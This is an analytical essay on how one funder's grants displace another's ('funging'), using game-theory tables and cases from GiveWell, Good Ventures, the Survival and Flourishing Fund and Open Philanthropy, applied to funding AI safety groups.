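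Some studies measure the effect of government spending on total private giving or on giving to whole fields, rather than to individual charities. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reports little evidence that government spending reduces private giving. But total giving can hold steady while one charity loses money to another. De Wit's *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (2017) found signs of such shifts between fields in data from 19 countries, where government spending on health and social protection seemed to push donors toward the environment, international aid and the arts. *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2018) found no link between government spending and the level of giving to different fields. For a donor to one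 AI safety group, these findings are more useful for judging where displaced money goes next than for estimating f. Total funding for AI safety could stay stable even with full displacement at every group in the field.

### Replacement money in research

Scientists who fail to get one grant often apply for another, which makes it hard to tell what a grant achieved. In a 2011 study, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared researchers who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with researchers who narrowly missed them. Winning a grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. Jacob and Lefgren cautioned that this understates the money's effect, partly because the researchers who missed out may have had other funding that was missing from the data.

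Suppose each grant produces two papers, and half of the rejected researchers get the same amount of money from another funder. The researchers who won grants will then average only one more paper than those who were rejected. That difference correctly measures how much the NIH's decision changed the researchers' output, but it would be the same if each grant produced only one paper and none of the rejected researchers found other funding.

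The two cases differ in their value to the field. If half of the rejected applicants would have found other money, f is 0.5, and each winning grant frees half its amount for another funder to spend. A donor who looks only at the winners' extra papers would miss whatever the freed money achieves. An evaluator would need to know the researchers' total funding as well as their publications to tell the two cases apart.

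Studies of universities suggest that research grants can also attract money. Andreoni and colleagues cite Laura Connolly's 1997 finding that universities' internal research funding tended to rise with outside funding, and Payne's 2001 finding that government grants to a university increased private donations to it. Connolly's result is a correlation, so it may partly reflect strong departments attracting both kinds of money. Payne studied private donors, who may learn more from a government grant than an AI safety funder with its own technical staff would.

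AI safety researchers who are turned down for a grant can probably find other money more easily if they are well connected. A well-known lab can approach several of the largest funders directly, while an independent researcher may have access only to open programs, which account for a small part of the field's money. A grant to the independent researcher is therefore less likely to replace money that would have come anyway, even if the lab's work is better.

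### What grantees and donors report

Grantees can describe reactions that don't appear in tax returns. In an online discussion among donors to animal charities, one donor asked whether giving $1,000 to Legal Impact for Chickens, then about two years old, would lead the Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations for animal charities, to give it less. By the donor's values, the fund's average grant was perhaps a third to half as good as a grant to this charity. If the fund gave the charity $1,000 less, the donor's gift would therefore lose half to two-thirds of its value.

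The charity's representative replied that it hadn't noticed much funging and that the opposite seemed more common. Its applications sometimes mentioned how many donors it already had, and it had heard that some large funders preferred groups that had already raised a certain amount. The one exception was a funder that refused it a small grant, partly because it had already raised too much to qualify. The representative thought this loss was outweighed by the larger gifts that earlier support had helped to attract.

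Another participant pointed out that the Animal Welfare Fund asks on its application form what would happen if the fund didn't pay. This person guessed that a charity that received a donation covering one extra month of costs would request one month less in its next application. The fund could then give the money it saved to the weakest project it was willing to support. In that case f would be 1, but the displacement would happen only at the next renewal.

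Both accounts could be right. Early gifts might help a new charity get its first large grant, and later gifts might reduce the amount it needs from the same funder. The charity's experience is also incomplete evidence, because it may never learn that a funder had considered giving more. It identified the one clear case of displacement only because the funder explained its refusal. Charities also have an interest in reassuring donors that their gifts make a difference, although this one acknowledged that it might not understand how funders think.

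Like this part of animal charity, AI safety has a small community of funders who pay attention to one another. The participants' reports show plausible ways f could be positive or negative, but one charity's experience can't show which sign is more common.

### How AI safety could measure its own rate

A version of the British lottery study might be possible with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which publishes both its recommended grants and a list of worthwhile ones that it left for others to fund. Researchers could compare the later budgets of groups just above and just below SFF's funding cutoff. If groups that missed out soon raised the same amount elsewhere, SFF's grants probably had a high displacement rate. The public list would make those groups more likely to raise the money, because it advertises them to other donors.

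Such a study would have far fewer cases than the lottery study, and AI safety groups' budgets can change so quickly that the effect of a modest grant would be hard to see. Researchers would need the groups' full accounts, since public records omit some of the largest grants. They would also have to follow the groups through at least one grant renewal to detect delayed displacement.

Funders could measure displacement more directly by recording how much they plan to give before they learn what others have given, then comparing that amount with the final grant. Any reduction would be displacement, provided nothing else had changed the funder's mind. This method would miss money that the grantee never requested because it already had another donor's gift. Funders might also want to keep their plans private until the grants are final, so that other donors don't give less in response.

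## Why funders hold back to let others pay

When one funder's grant leads another to give less, each has a reason to let the other go first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described the problem in 2014 in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. Two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they do best to give the charity nothing and spend their money elsewhere, so both gain by hiding their intentions and waiting. Karnofsky's ideal solution was for Alice and Bob to be honest with each other and pay half each.

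### The giver's dilemma as a game

Suppose two funders can each afford one project, and both value a safety lab's new project at 10. Each also has a second choice that it values at 6 and the other funder values at 0. A funder that holds back from the lab's project funds its second choice instead. If both fund the lab's project in full, the lab gets twice as much money as it can use.

The table shows what each outcome is worth, with the first funder's value before the second's.

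| | Second funder pays | Second funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First funder pays** | 10, 10 | 10, 16 |
| **First funder waits** | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

A funder that waits while the other pays gets 10 + 6 = 16, because the lab's project goes ahead and the funder can still pay for its second choice. The one that pays gets only 10. If they split the cost, each has half its budget left for its second choice and gets 10 + 3 = 13, assuming half the money does half the good.

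Each funder wants the other to pay, but would rather pay than see the project fail, since 10 is better than 6. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, refusing to cooperate is the better choice whatever the other player does. The giver's dilemma becomes more like that if the funders' second choices are worth slightly more than the project. If they were worth 11, neither funder would pay for the project alone, and each would end up with 11 instead of the 15.5 they would each get by splitting the cost.

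Suppose again that second choices are worth 6, but that neither funder knows what the other will do. If the other pays with probability p, paying is worth 10 and waiting is worth 16p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 10p. These are equal when p is 0.4, so a funder should wait if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to pay, and pay if it thinks the chance is lower. The only stable outcome in which both behave the same way is a mixed equilibrium, where each pays with probability 0.4.

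In that equilibrium, both funders wait 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and the project goes unfunded. Both pay 16 percent of the time, and exactly one pays the remaining 48 percent. Each funder gets 10 on average, which is 3 less than it would get by splitting and no more than it would get by always paying.

The problem gets worse when funders have better alternatives. If their second choices are worth 9, each funder pays 10 percent of the time and the project goes unfunded 81 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if the second choices are worth 2. Adding funders also makes it worse, because each can hope that one of the others will pay. With second choices worth 6, the project goes unfunded about 46 percent of the time with three equally keen funders and about 53 percent with five.

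This is a possible drawback of having more large funders, which *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) recommends. Lewars argues that grantees are safer when another funder could replace their main one, but acknowledges that coordination takes more effort with more funders. The game also leaves out the benefit that new funders may like projects nobody else would have supported.

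The probabilities represent each funder's uncertainty about the other's plans, not random choices. Funders can often reduce that uncertainty by talking to each other. They can also fund a project later, so waiting may delay it without ending it, though a lab with two months of salaries in the bank may not survive the delay.

When two funders have the same favorite project, one can try to make the other pay for it by spending its own money elsewhere first. The other must then fund the project or let it fail. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* points out that two donors may both do this at once, each assuming that the other will support the project, which then gets nothing.

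Funders also wait because they want the reassurance of seeing someone else give first. In Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken*, a blogger complains about foundations that won't act until they see other foundations acting. An early gift from someone else makes such a foundation more likely to give. A grantee that hears "not yet" may have trouble telling whether a funder wants reassurance or hopes someone else will pay.

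### How GiveWell and a donor split the difference

In 2014 a donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted SCI to raise at most $6.3 million. The donor relied on GiveWell's analysis of how SCI could use money, but was more enthusiastic about the charity than GiveWell was and put the maximum at $8.3 million. Good Ventures was giving SCI $3 million. Those two gifts and other expected income would bring SCI to GiveWell's maximum with little or no help from GiveWell's other readers.

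GiveWell considered what would happen if it made full use of the donor's information. It would count the $1 million toward its own target and recommend that much less from everyone else. SCI would raise about $6.3 million, the same as without the donor, so the displacement rate, f, would be 1. If the donor had said nothing, GiveWell would have recommended another $1 million for SCI, and the donor could have added $1 million at the end of the giving season. SCI would then have raised about $7.3 million, with an f of 0, so the donor's honesty risked leaving SCI with $1 million less.

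They settled on $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals. The donor's $1 million therefore raised SCI's income by $500,000, and f was 0.5. GiveWell thought ignoring the donor's plans would be unfair to the readers who relied on its advice, but using the information fully would have antagonized the donor and discouraged such openness in the future.

The compromise didn't depend on how high the donor's ceiling was, as long as it was at least $7.3 million. A reader of the post, David Barry, considered a rule that did, which averaged the two ceilings, weighting each by the money behind it. With the real figures, this gave a target of $6.77 million, close to the actual settlement. But if the donor had named a ceiling of $25 million, a $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million. Barry preferred a formula that counted only the $7.3 million that the donor could have achieved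 alone. This gave a target of about $6.5 million, so the gift would have added only about $220,000.

Later that month, in the second part of *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, GiveWell offered similar terms to any donor who disagreed with its limits. If it could verify a donor's gift to a charity, it would raise that charity's limit by half the amount of the gift when distributing money that other people had left to its discretion. GiveWell admitted that some donors might prefer to hide their gifts or wait until it had distributed most of this money. It expected few to do so, partly because it would eventually learn about the gifts from the charities' total income.

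GiveWell was also reluctant to offset gifts from donors who simply liked one charity more than GiveWell did, but it was much more willing to give less when a charity was running out of room for more funding. The same distinction applies to AI safety labs. A funder avoids waste if it withholds money because a lab has nobody left to hire, but it overrides the other donor's choice if it withholds money to restore its own preferred balance between labs.

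### The $200,000 that Open Philanthropy subtracted

In 2024 an online commenter accused Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, of going back on a promise to an AI safety project. The commenter said Open Philanthropy had approved a grant, learned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had promised the project money, and then cut its own grant by exactly that amount. The commenter had heard the story secondhand and named neither the source nor the project.

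The commenter later apologized and corrected the story, sharing an account from a person involved, who also remained anonymous. The project had applied to Open Philanthropy and was in discussions with it in late 2022 or early 2023. During that time, the project received $200,000 through SFF's speculation grants, which SFF's advisers can make before its main funding round. Open Philanthropy then offered to cover the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000, and broke no promise in doing so.

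If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have covered the lower budget in full, f was 1. The person involved understood why Open Philanthropy wanted to pay less than it would have without SFF, but objected that it had subtracted the full $200,000 without talking to SFF. The subtraction freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's priorities and nothing for SFF's.

The subtraction may also have been too large. Some of SFF's money was unrestricted, so the group could have spent it outside the program Open Philanthropy was considering. If the group had planned to spend $80,000 elsewhere, only $120,000 of SFF's money overlapped with Open Philanthropy's grant. The person involved regretted not making this clear to Open Philanthropy.

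An Open Philanthropy employee replied that they had checked internally but weren't sure which project this was. They agreed that it was generally bad to agree to fund something and then offset another grantmaker's money in full, though they wanted to know the specifics. They did not say whether full offsetting was acceptable before Open Philanthropy had agreed to a grant, the situation in the corrected account.

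Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the practice from experience. Open Philanthropy had approved a grant for Nanda, but another funder had meanwhile given a smaller amount, so Open Philanthropy agreed to pay only the difference. Nanda found this "extremely reasonable." The money was for salary over a fixed period of research, so a larger total wouldn't have led to more work.

Nanda added that extra money can make a project worse if it leads a group to expand too quickly. Waiting for every other funder to decide is also slow, so a funder might reasonably promise the full amount and cut it to half if someone else later agrees to share the cost. But Nanda saw that offsetting could encourage grantees to be dishonest about their funding and discourage other grantmakers, and thought partial offsetting was probably better.

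These are two personal accounts, one of them anonymous, so they can't show how often Open Philanthropy offset other funders' grants. Offsetting a grant was easier to justify for Nanda, who had no use for more money, than for a project that had also proposed a larger budget.

### Meeting halfway

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and has recommended grants for SFF, described a compromise in the same discussion for two funders that give similar amounts each year but disagree about how much a group should receive. Each funder pays half of the total it wants the group to have. Suppose Habryka wants a group to have $200,000 and another funder wants it to have $400,000. Habryka recommends $100,000 and the other funder pays $200,000, so the group gets $300,000, halfway between the two totals.

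The rule also applies when a funder learns of another's grant after recommending its own. Suppose Habryka has already recommended the full $200,000, and the other funder then adds $200,000 to bring the group up to $400,000. Habryka thinks it would be reasonable to cut the first grant to $100,000, which again leaves the group with $300,000. The other funder's $200,000 has displaced $100,000, so f is 0.5, as in the SCI settlement.

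The halfway rule relies on honesty. If Habryka pretended to want the group to have nothing, the other funder would still pay $200,000. The group would then have exactly what Habryka really wanted, and Habryka's side would have paid nothing.

Equal shares are also hard on a small funder. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving gave more than eleven times as much to AI safety in 2025 as SFF did. If SFF paid half of what it thought each shared grantee should get, it would soon run out of money. If both funders wanted a grantee to get the same total and paid in proportion to their giving, SFF would pay about 8 percent of it. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) adopts a proportional rule of this kind for a joint funding round.

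Michelle Hutchinson, another reader of the 2014 post, doubted that splitting was ideal. Hutchinson argued that splitting is the best solution if Alice and Bob each trust their own judgment more than the other's. If they have similar values, they could instead pool what they know and agree on the next-best charity. One would then fund their shared favorite and the other the next-best, and neither would mind which one they funded. Hutchinson acknowledged that similar values were a strong assumption.

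In the game, Hutchinson's proposal means that both funders value the same second project at 6. Each then gets 16 whichever one pays for the lab, so neither has a reason to hide its plans. Partial agreement also helps: if each funder values the other's second choice at 4, the one that pays for the lab gets 14 and the other gets 16, which reduces the disadvantage of paying from 6 to 2.

Pooling judgment should work best when AI safety funders want the same outcome but have different information about which research will help. If one funder has talked to a lab's former employees and another has read its unpublished results, they may agree once they share what they know. They will probably still disagree if one would spend the money it saves on global health and the other cares only about AI. In that case, they need a rule for sharing the cost.

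### What grantees learn from full offsetting

Suppose a large funder pays a group's $600,000 budget minus whatever the group has raised elsewhere. A group that reports a $200,000 grant from SFF gets $400,000 from the large funder and has $600,000 in total. If it hides the SFF grant, it gets the full $600,000 and has $800,000, so reporting the grant costs it $200,000. If the large funder subtracted only half of other grants, reporting the grant would still cost the group $100,000.

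A group can get the same advantage without lying. It can apply to the large funder first and delay its other applications until that grant is final. The large funder may give less at the next renewal, but the group has the extra money until then. Full offsetting also gives a group that follows the rules no reason to raise money elsewhere, since each dollar it raises reduces its largest grant by a dollar.

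Groups may also change which activities they present as short of money. In his guide *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns against asking only what one more dollar would achieve, because this rewards organizations for putting their best work at risk. Suppose two groups each have a main program that produces 10 units of value per dollar and a side project that produces 3. One pays for its main program and asks a funder to support the side project. The other does the reverse. A funder that looks only at the next dollar will choose the second group, although the first managed its money more responsibly.

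### What other funders learn

If a large funder always fills a charity's remaining funding gap, smaller donors can't increase the charity's income unless they give more than the whole gap. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, the economist warned that this could push donors toward less effective charities, where their gifts would still make a difference. Ali expected donors to take a couple of years to notice. People in economic experiments also tend to adjust gradually when their incentives change.

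In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected to treating other donors as opponents before they had acted like opponents. GiveWell had some evidence that most donors didn't act that way. In 2014 it consulted five longtime supporters of its recommended charities, who weren't particularly concerned that GiveWell might offset people's gifts. GiveWell's impression was that very few donors cared about the issue. But these donors relied on GiveWell's research, and the people who allocate money in AI safety are more likely to think about what other funders will do.

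Zvi Mowshowitz held back to let others pay when he evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2024. He thought highly of METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and called its work great. But METR was well known even outside the usual AI safety funders, and its budget was growing larger than SFF's. He thought it made sense to "save my powder" for groups that would have more trouble finding substitute funding (Zvi, 2024, *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*). The same reasoning counted against large grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organization. Mowshowitz also gave low priority to programs that train new researchers, partly because other funders were likely to favor them.

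This is sensible for a single evaluator. In the game above, a funder should hold back whenever the chance that someone else will pay is above 40 percent. But if every evaluator reasons this way about METR, METR could end up with less money than a weaker group with one devoted supporter. Zvi reduced that risk by still valuing small grants to well-known groups as a sign of endorsement.

Evaluators can also hold back strategically within a single funding round. Habryka told Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that evaluators may avoid ranking an organization highly because they expect others to recommend it first. The evaluator can then direct more money to personal favorites. Habryka therefore wants donors to decide last, after checking the evaluators' reasoning for signs of gaming.

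Donors who know what others plan have an advantage over those who don't. A participant in another online discussion illustrated this with 100 fund managers who control equal amounts of money. Half of them want to hold only stocks, and the other half want an even mix of stocks and bonds. If they all invest according to their own views, 75 percent of the money goes into stocks. But if the second half know what the first half are doing, they can put all their money into bonds and make the overall portfolio the even mix they wanted. Donors who disagree about how to divide money between technical research and AI policy could do the same. The participant worried that funders would respond by keeping their grants secret.

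GiveWell faced a version of this problem when it considered publishing running totals of donations to its recommended charities. Frequent updates would have let donors cancel out one another's gifts and rewarded those who waited. It decided to post a notice only when a charity seemed certain to reach its maximum funding. Donors could then avoid giving to a charity that already had enough, but before the notice they had less information to help them offset one another's gifts.

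## Filling the gap, matching, or paying a fixed share

Two funders can settle a giver's dilemma by talking, but a foundation can't negotiate with thousands of individual donors. Good Ventures faced this problem in 2015, when it asked GiveWell how much to give to charities that GiveWell also recommended to the public. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Karnofsky compared three policies. The foundation could fill whatever gap remained after everyone else had given, match each dollar others gave, or commit to a fixed share of the gap regardless of what others did. Karnofsky called the fixed share "splitting."

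### What an extra dollar does under each policy

Suppose a charity can use $10 million and small donors give it $3 million. A large funder that fills the gap pays the other $7 million. If a small donor gives one more dollar, the large funder pays a dollar less and the charity still gets $10 million. A large funder that matches small donations pays $3 million, and the extra dollar adds $2 to the charity's total. A large funder that has committed to half of the $10 million pays $5 million, and the extra dollar adds $1.

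The table shows the charity's total under each policy for three levels of small-donor giving.

| Large funder's policy | Small donors give $1M | Small donors give $3M | Small donors give $6M | One more small-donor dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | $10M | $10M | $10M | $0 (f = 1) |
| Match each dollar | $2M | $6M | $12M | $2 (f = −1) |
| Pay a fixed 50% | $6M | $8M | $11M | $1 (f = 0) |

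Of the three approaches, only filling the gap always gives the charity the right amount. But it leaves small donors no reason to keep giving unless they like the large funder's other grants. Karnofsky thought most small donors wouldn't notice, but he didn't want GiveWell's advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it. Paying the whole gap in advance wouldn't help, because GiveWell would then stop recommending those charities to the public, and the charities could lose tens of millions of dollars a year from individuals.

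Matching encourages small donors but lets them decide how much the large funder gives and to whom. Under matching, the charity in the table gets between a fifth of what it needs and $2 million more than it needs. With a fixed share, the total varies less, but the charity is still $2 million short when small donors give $3 million.

A fixed share avoids displacement only if the large funder doesn't base it on a forecast of what others will give. Suppose the funder expects $3 million from small donors and therefore sets its share at 70 percent. If the donors give $4 million and the funder lowers its share to 60 percent the next year, it is filling the gap with a year's delay.

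The economist S. Nageeb Ali hadn't come across splitting before GiveWell asked about it in 2016, but he thought it was defensible. The large funder moves first, so small donors know how much they must raise between them. Ali suggested a compromise in which the large funder pays half the gap, waits for other gifts, and then pays half of what is left. In the example, it would pay $5 million and later another $1 million, bringing the charity's total to $9 million. An extra dollar from a small donor would reduce the second payment by 50 cents, so f would be 0.5.

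Another version would guarantee the charity at least 80 percent of what it needs. Small donors' gifts would add nothing to the charity's budget until they totaled $3 million, and each dollar after that would add a full dollar. A donor would have to guess how much others would give to know whether their own gift would add anything.

### How Good Ventures split the gap in 2015

GiveWell ranked parts of each charity's funding gap separately, because a charity's first million dollars can achieve much more than its twentieth. It treated $24.9 million as "must-fund." This included at least $1 million for each of its four top charities, to encourage other charities to seek a recommendation. It also included money to help the top charities grow, such as $6.5 million that would let the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) work in a fifth country.

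GiveWell then added up a wider set of funding gaps, including the must-fund gaps, that suited individual donors and seemed significantly better to fill than giving cash to very poor people. These gaps came to $88.8 million. GiveWell advised Good Ventures to pay the full must-fund amount or half of the wider set, whichever was larger. Half of the wider set was larger, so the total became $44.4 million.

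Good Ventures funded the highest-ranked gaps first and worked down the list until the $44.4 million ran out, rather than paying half of each charity's gap. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) lists the resulting grants in millions of dollars.

| Charity | Total gap | Must-fund part | Good Ventures' grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 98.2 | 6.5 | 22.8 |
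| Deworm the World | 19.0 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| GiveDirectly | 84.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 26.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 227.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |

The policy left $44.4 million of the wider set for individuals, but GiveWell expected them to give only about $15 million by the end of January. GiveWell was therefore prepared to leave unfunded about $29 million of work that it considered clearly better than cash transfers.

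Jamie Cassidy, a reader, called this a terrible waste and proposed that Good Ventures pay for all the must-fund gaps plus half of the rest of the wider set, a total of $56.85 million. Karnofsky replied that individuals should eventually cover half of the whole set, including the must-fund part. He also disagreed that leaving work unfunded was a terrible waste, because Good Ventures would keep the money and spend it later on the best opportunities it could find. In terms of the displacement formula, he thought n, the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' next use, was probably only a little lower than g, the value of a dollar at the top charities.

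GiveWell chose 50 percent partly because it seemed reasonable for one committed foundation to pay as much as all other donors combined. GiveWell also wanted a number that nobody could mistake for a forecast of that year's donations. Karnofsky later said that an obviously arbitrary share made the commitment more credible.

The policy lasted one giving season. In 2016 Good Ventures began setting its budget for the top charities independently of the size of their funding gaps. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $50 million that year. Karnofsky had come to think, very tentatively, that the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give might do more good than a dollar given to the top charities now.

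Karnofsky illustrated this with four ways the foundation might find much better uses for billions of dollars, such as reducing risks from advanced AI. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to the top charities, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34 percent. Even if the last dollar were otherwise worth nothing, its expected value would be about 1.7 times that of such a gift.

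This suggested giving the top charities very little, but Karnofsky didn't want to cut their funding suddenly based on such an unstable guess. Splitting remained Open Philanthropy's default for the hardest coordination problems, but it no longer determined the top charities' grants.

### Hoffman's objections and Karnofsky's replies

Hoffman argued that Good Ventures shouldn't treat other donors as adversaries. He compared the funders to two doctors facing an epidemic, one certain that it is malaria and the other certain that it is bird flu. Each doctor can order 5,000 doses of the drug they trust or 10,000 doses of the drug their colleague trusts. The village gets 10,000 useful doses if each orders the other's drug but only 5,000 if each orders their own, so both doctors should want to cooperate even though they disagree. Hoffman wanted Good Ventures to start by cooperating, which meant funding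 the top charities in full, and to hold back only if other donors began to shirk.

In a reply to the forum version of Hoffman's essay, Karnofsky denied that splitting was adversarial. He described it as an attempt to reach the result that a friendly discussion with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible. Full funding would also have been hard to reverse if other donors had left as soon as Good Ventures arrived. Hoffman's strategy is easier to use against one other funder than against thousands, because if some small donors shirk, the foundation can retaliate only by giving the charity less, which also hurts the donors who kept giving.

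Hoffman also objected that splitting left lives unsaved to prevent a problem that might not exist, and suggested surveying past donors to find out. Karnofsky had already said that a survey might be persuasive but would be difficult, because the least attentive donors were the greatest concern. Andreoni and Payne found that American charities lost donations mainly because they cut their own fundraising, which gives some support to both sides. GiveWell raised money for its top charities by recommending them, so if it stopped recommending them once Good Ventures had filled their funding gaps, individual giving could fall even if no donor had tried to shirk.

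Hoffman also thought the 50 percent share was far out of proportion to the foundation's wealth. In *GiveWell*, Hoffman assumed that Good Ventures would eventually give away $10 billion, or $500 million a year over 20 years. The roughly $50 million it gave the top charities was therefore about 10 percent of its annual giving. By the same standard, someone who earned $80,000 and gave a tenth to charity would owe the top charities only $800. Hoffman guessed that many of GiveWell's donors already gave them more than that.

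Hoffman then compared the $500 million with the roughly $40 million that GiveWell had moved from other donors in 2015. On that basis, Good Ventures' fair share was about 93 percent. Hoffman expected other donors to give less in 2016, a less unusual year. Even allowing for later growth in their giving, Hoffman thought the share should be well above 80 percent. A share of 93 percent would have raised Good Ventures' grants from $44.4 million to about $82 million.

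Karnofsky replied that individual giving was likely to grow, and would grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. If Good Ventures based its share only on what people gave today, that share would rise whenever they gave less, which would reward them for holding back. Karnofsky thought 50 percent was within the range of a fair long-term share. This is a reasonable defense of a share below 93 percent, but it doesn't show that 50 percent was better than 70. Neither side had measured how much faster individual giving would grow if Good Ventures paid less.

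They also disagreed about how donors would interpret the policy. Hoffman argued that partial funding made money look scarce when Good Ventures could have paid for everything, and suggested offering refunds to people who felt misled. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had been open about its reasons. Most donors believed that their gifts would deliver bednets that otherwise wouldn't be delivered, which was close to the truth.

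Splitting is easiest to defend when donors disagree about second choices. Karnofsky had told Cassidy that many donors were uncomfortable with some of Good Ventures' other grants. If Good Ventures filled every remaining gap, a donor who gave $1,000 for nets would in effect be paying for those grants. For that donor, n might be close to 0 even if Good Ventures thought it was nearly as high as g.

A commenter on Hoffman's essay argued that when two donors share a favorite charity but have different second choices, full cooperation means neither pays for the favorite alone. Hoffman replied that donors could tell each other about gifts as they made them, and that Good Ventures could pay part of the gap first and top it up later. If a charity still ended up with too much, Good Ventures could give it less the next year. These steps would prevent waste, but they are still gap filling, so a donor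 who disliked Good Ventures' other grants would still be helping to pay for them.

### When an unfilled gap carries over

GiveWell presented splitting as a way to avoid even the appearance of funging, and Karnofsky told one reader that a donated dollar would have a full dollar's worth of impact that year. Carl Shulman, a researcher who consulted on the Open Philanthropy Project, pointed out in 2016 that this might not last. If part of a gap stays open until the next year, the large funder pays its share of what remains, so an earlier gift reduces the amount it pays.

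Suppose a charity has a $10 million funding gap that stays open until someone fills it, and a large funder pays half of whatever is left each year. The table compares what happens over two years if nobody else gives and if a small donor gives $1 million in the first year.

| | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Large funder pays in year 1 | $5M | $5M |
| Small donor pays in year 1 | $0 | $1M |
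| Gap carried into year 2 | $5M | $4M |
| Large funder pays in year 2 | $2.5M | $2M |
| Charity's total over two years | $7.5M | $8M |

In the first year the gift adds $1 million to the charity's income, so f is 0. By the end of the second year it has added $500,000, so f is 0.5. New needs in the second year don't change this, because the large funder would pay half of them with or without the gift. If the gap stays open and the funder keeps paying half of it, f reaches 0.75 after another year and 0.875 the year after that.

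The more often the funder recalculates its share, the faster this happens. Shulman imagined a funder that paid half of a $1 billion gap on December 1 and half of the remainder each day through December 31. Without any other donors, it would leave less than 50 cents unfilled. A small donor's gift on December 1 would have almost no effect on the final total.

Most real gaps don't stay open forever. A net distribution can lose its slot, or a government can find another partner. Let s be the large funder's share and c the fraction of an unfilled gap that survives to the next year. One dollar from a small donor reduces next year's gap by c dollars, so the large funder pays s × c less. The part of the reduction it doesn't absorb, (1 − s) × c, makes the gap smaller when the following year begins, and the process repeats. Adding up all the later years gives the long-run displacement rate:

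f = (s × c) / (1 − c × (1 − s))

Shulman's figures for a 50 percent share match this formula. The last column shows what would happen with an 80 percent share.

| Unfilled gap that survives each year | f with a 50% share | f with an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger share that Hoffman wanted would therefore have closed more of the gap but displaced more of each small donor's gift over time.

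Shulman thought some of GiveWell's top charities carried funding gaps over from one year to the next. The way GiveWell calculated AMF's gap in 2015 makes this plausible. AMF was negotiating $70.4 million in bed net distributions and had or expected $20.1 million to pay for them, so GiveWell put the gap at $50.3 million. Any earlier gift that AMF hadn't yet spent therefore reduced the gap dollar for dollar.

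The large funder could avoid the problem by paying its share of only the needs that are new each year. In the two-year example, it would pay nothing in the second year and the gift would keep its full effect, but the charity would have $6 million instead of $8 million. The funder could also estimate how much it will displace and add matching money to compensate. Either way, it gives up some control over how much the charity receives.

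A gift can also increase the next year's funding gap. Suppose $1 million lets a young charity open an office that needs an extra $500,000 the next year. A funder with a 50 percent share then pays $250,000 more, so f is −0.25. Shulman agreed with a reader that this kind of growth could offset some of the displacement.

### What carries over to AI safety

The arithmetic is the same for an AI safety lab as for a charity that hands out bed nets. Open Philanthropy was filling a gap when it subtracted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $200,000 from its offer to a project.

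The case for committing to a fixed share without negotiating is weaker in AI safety, because several major funders can discuss their plans with each other. Karnofsky recommended the approach for donors who couldn't be consulted, and thought two major donors could often discuss their plans honestly and agree on a fair split. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described an effort to be collegial and share notes, and said its interests overlapped with the OpenAI Foundation's (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

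Two funders who can talk still need to decide how to split the cost fairly. In *Summary of findings*, Cotton-Barratt and Leather use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing the gains from an agreement. Each funder first pays for any part of the gap that the other can't afford. They then divide the rest according to how much each prefers the shared project to its own second choice.

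To measure this, set the value of the other funder's second choice at 0 and the value of the funder's own second choice at 1. The value of the shared project on that scale is t. Funder A then pays this fraction of the remaining gap:

(1 + t<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>) / 2

If the result is below 0, A pays nothing, and if it is above 1, A pays everything.

In the giver's dilemma game, each funder values the lab's project at 10, its own second choice at 6 and the other's at 0, so t is 10/6, or about 1.67, for both, and each pays half. If B's second choice were worth 9, B's t would fall to about 1.11 and A would pay 78 percent, because A would gain more from the lab's project relative to its alternative. B therefore has a reason to exaggerate how good its second choice is, since that lowers its share.

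If B values its own second choice at 6 and A's at 4, B's t is (10 − 4) / (6 − 4), or 3. Under the formula, B then pays for the whole project, because B values what A will do with the money A saves. This could matter between Coefficient, which also funds global health, and a donor who cares only about AI. If Coefficient values the donor's other AI grants but the donor places no value on malaria nets, Coefficient should pay more.

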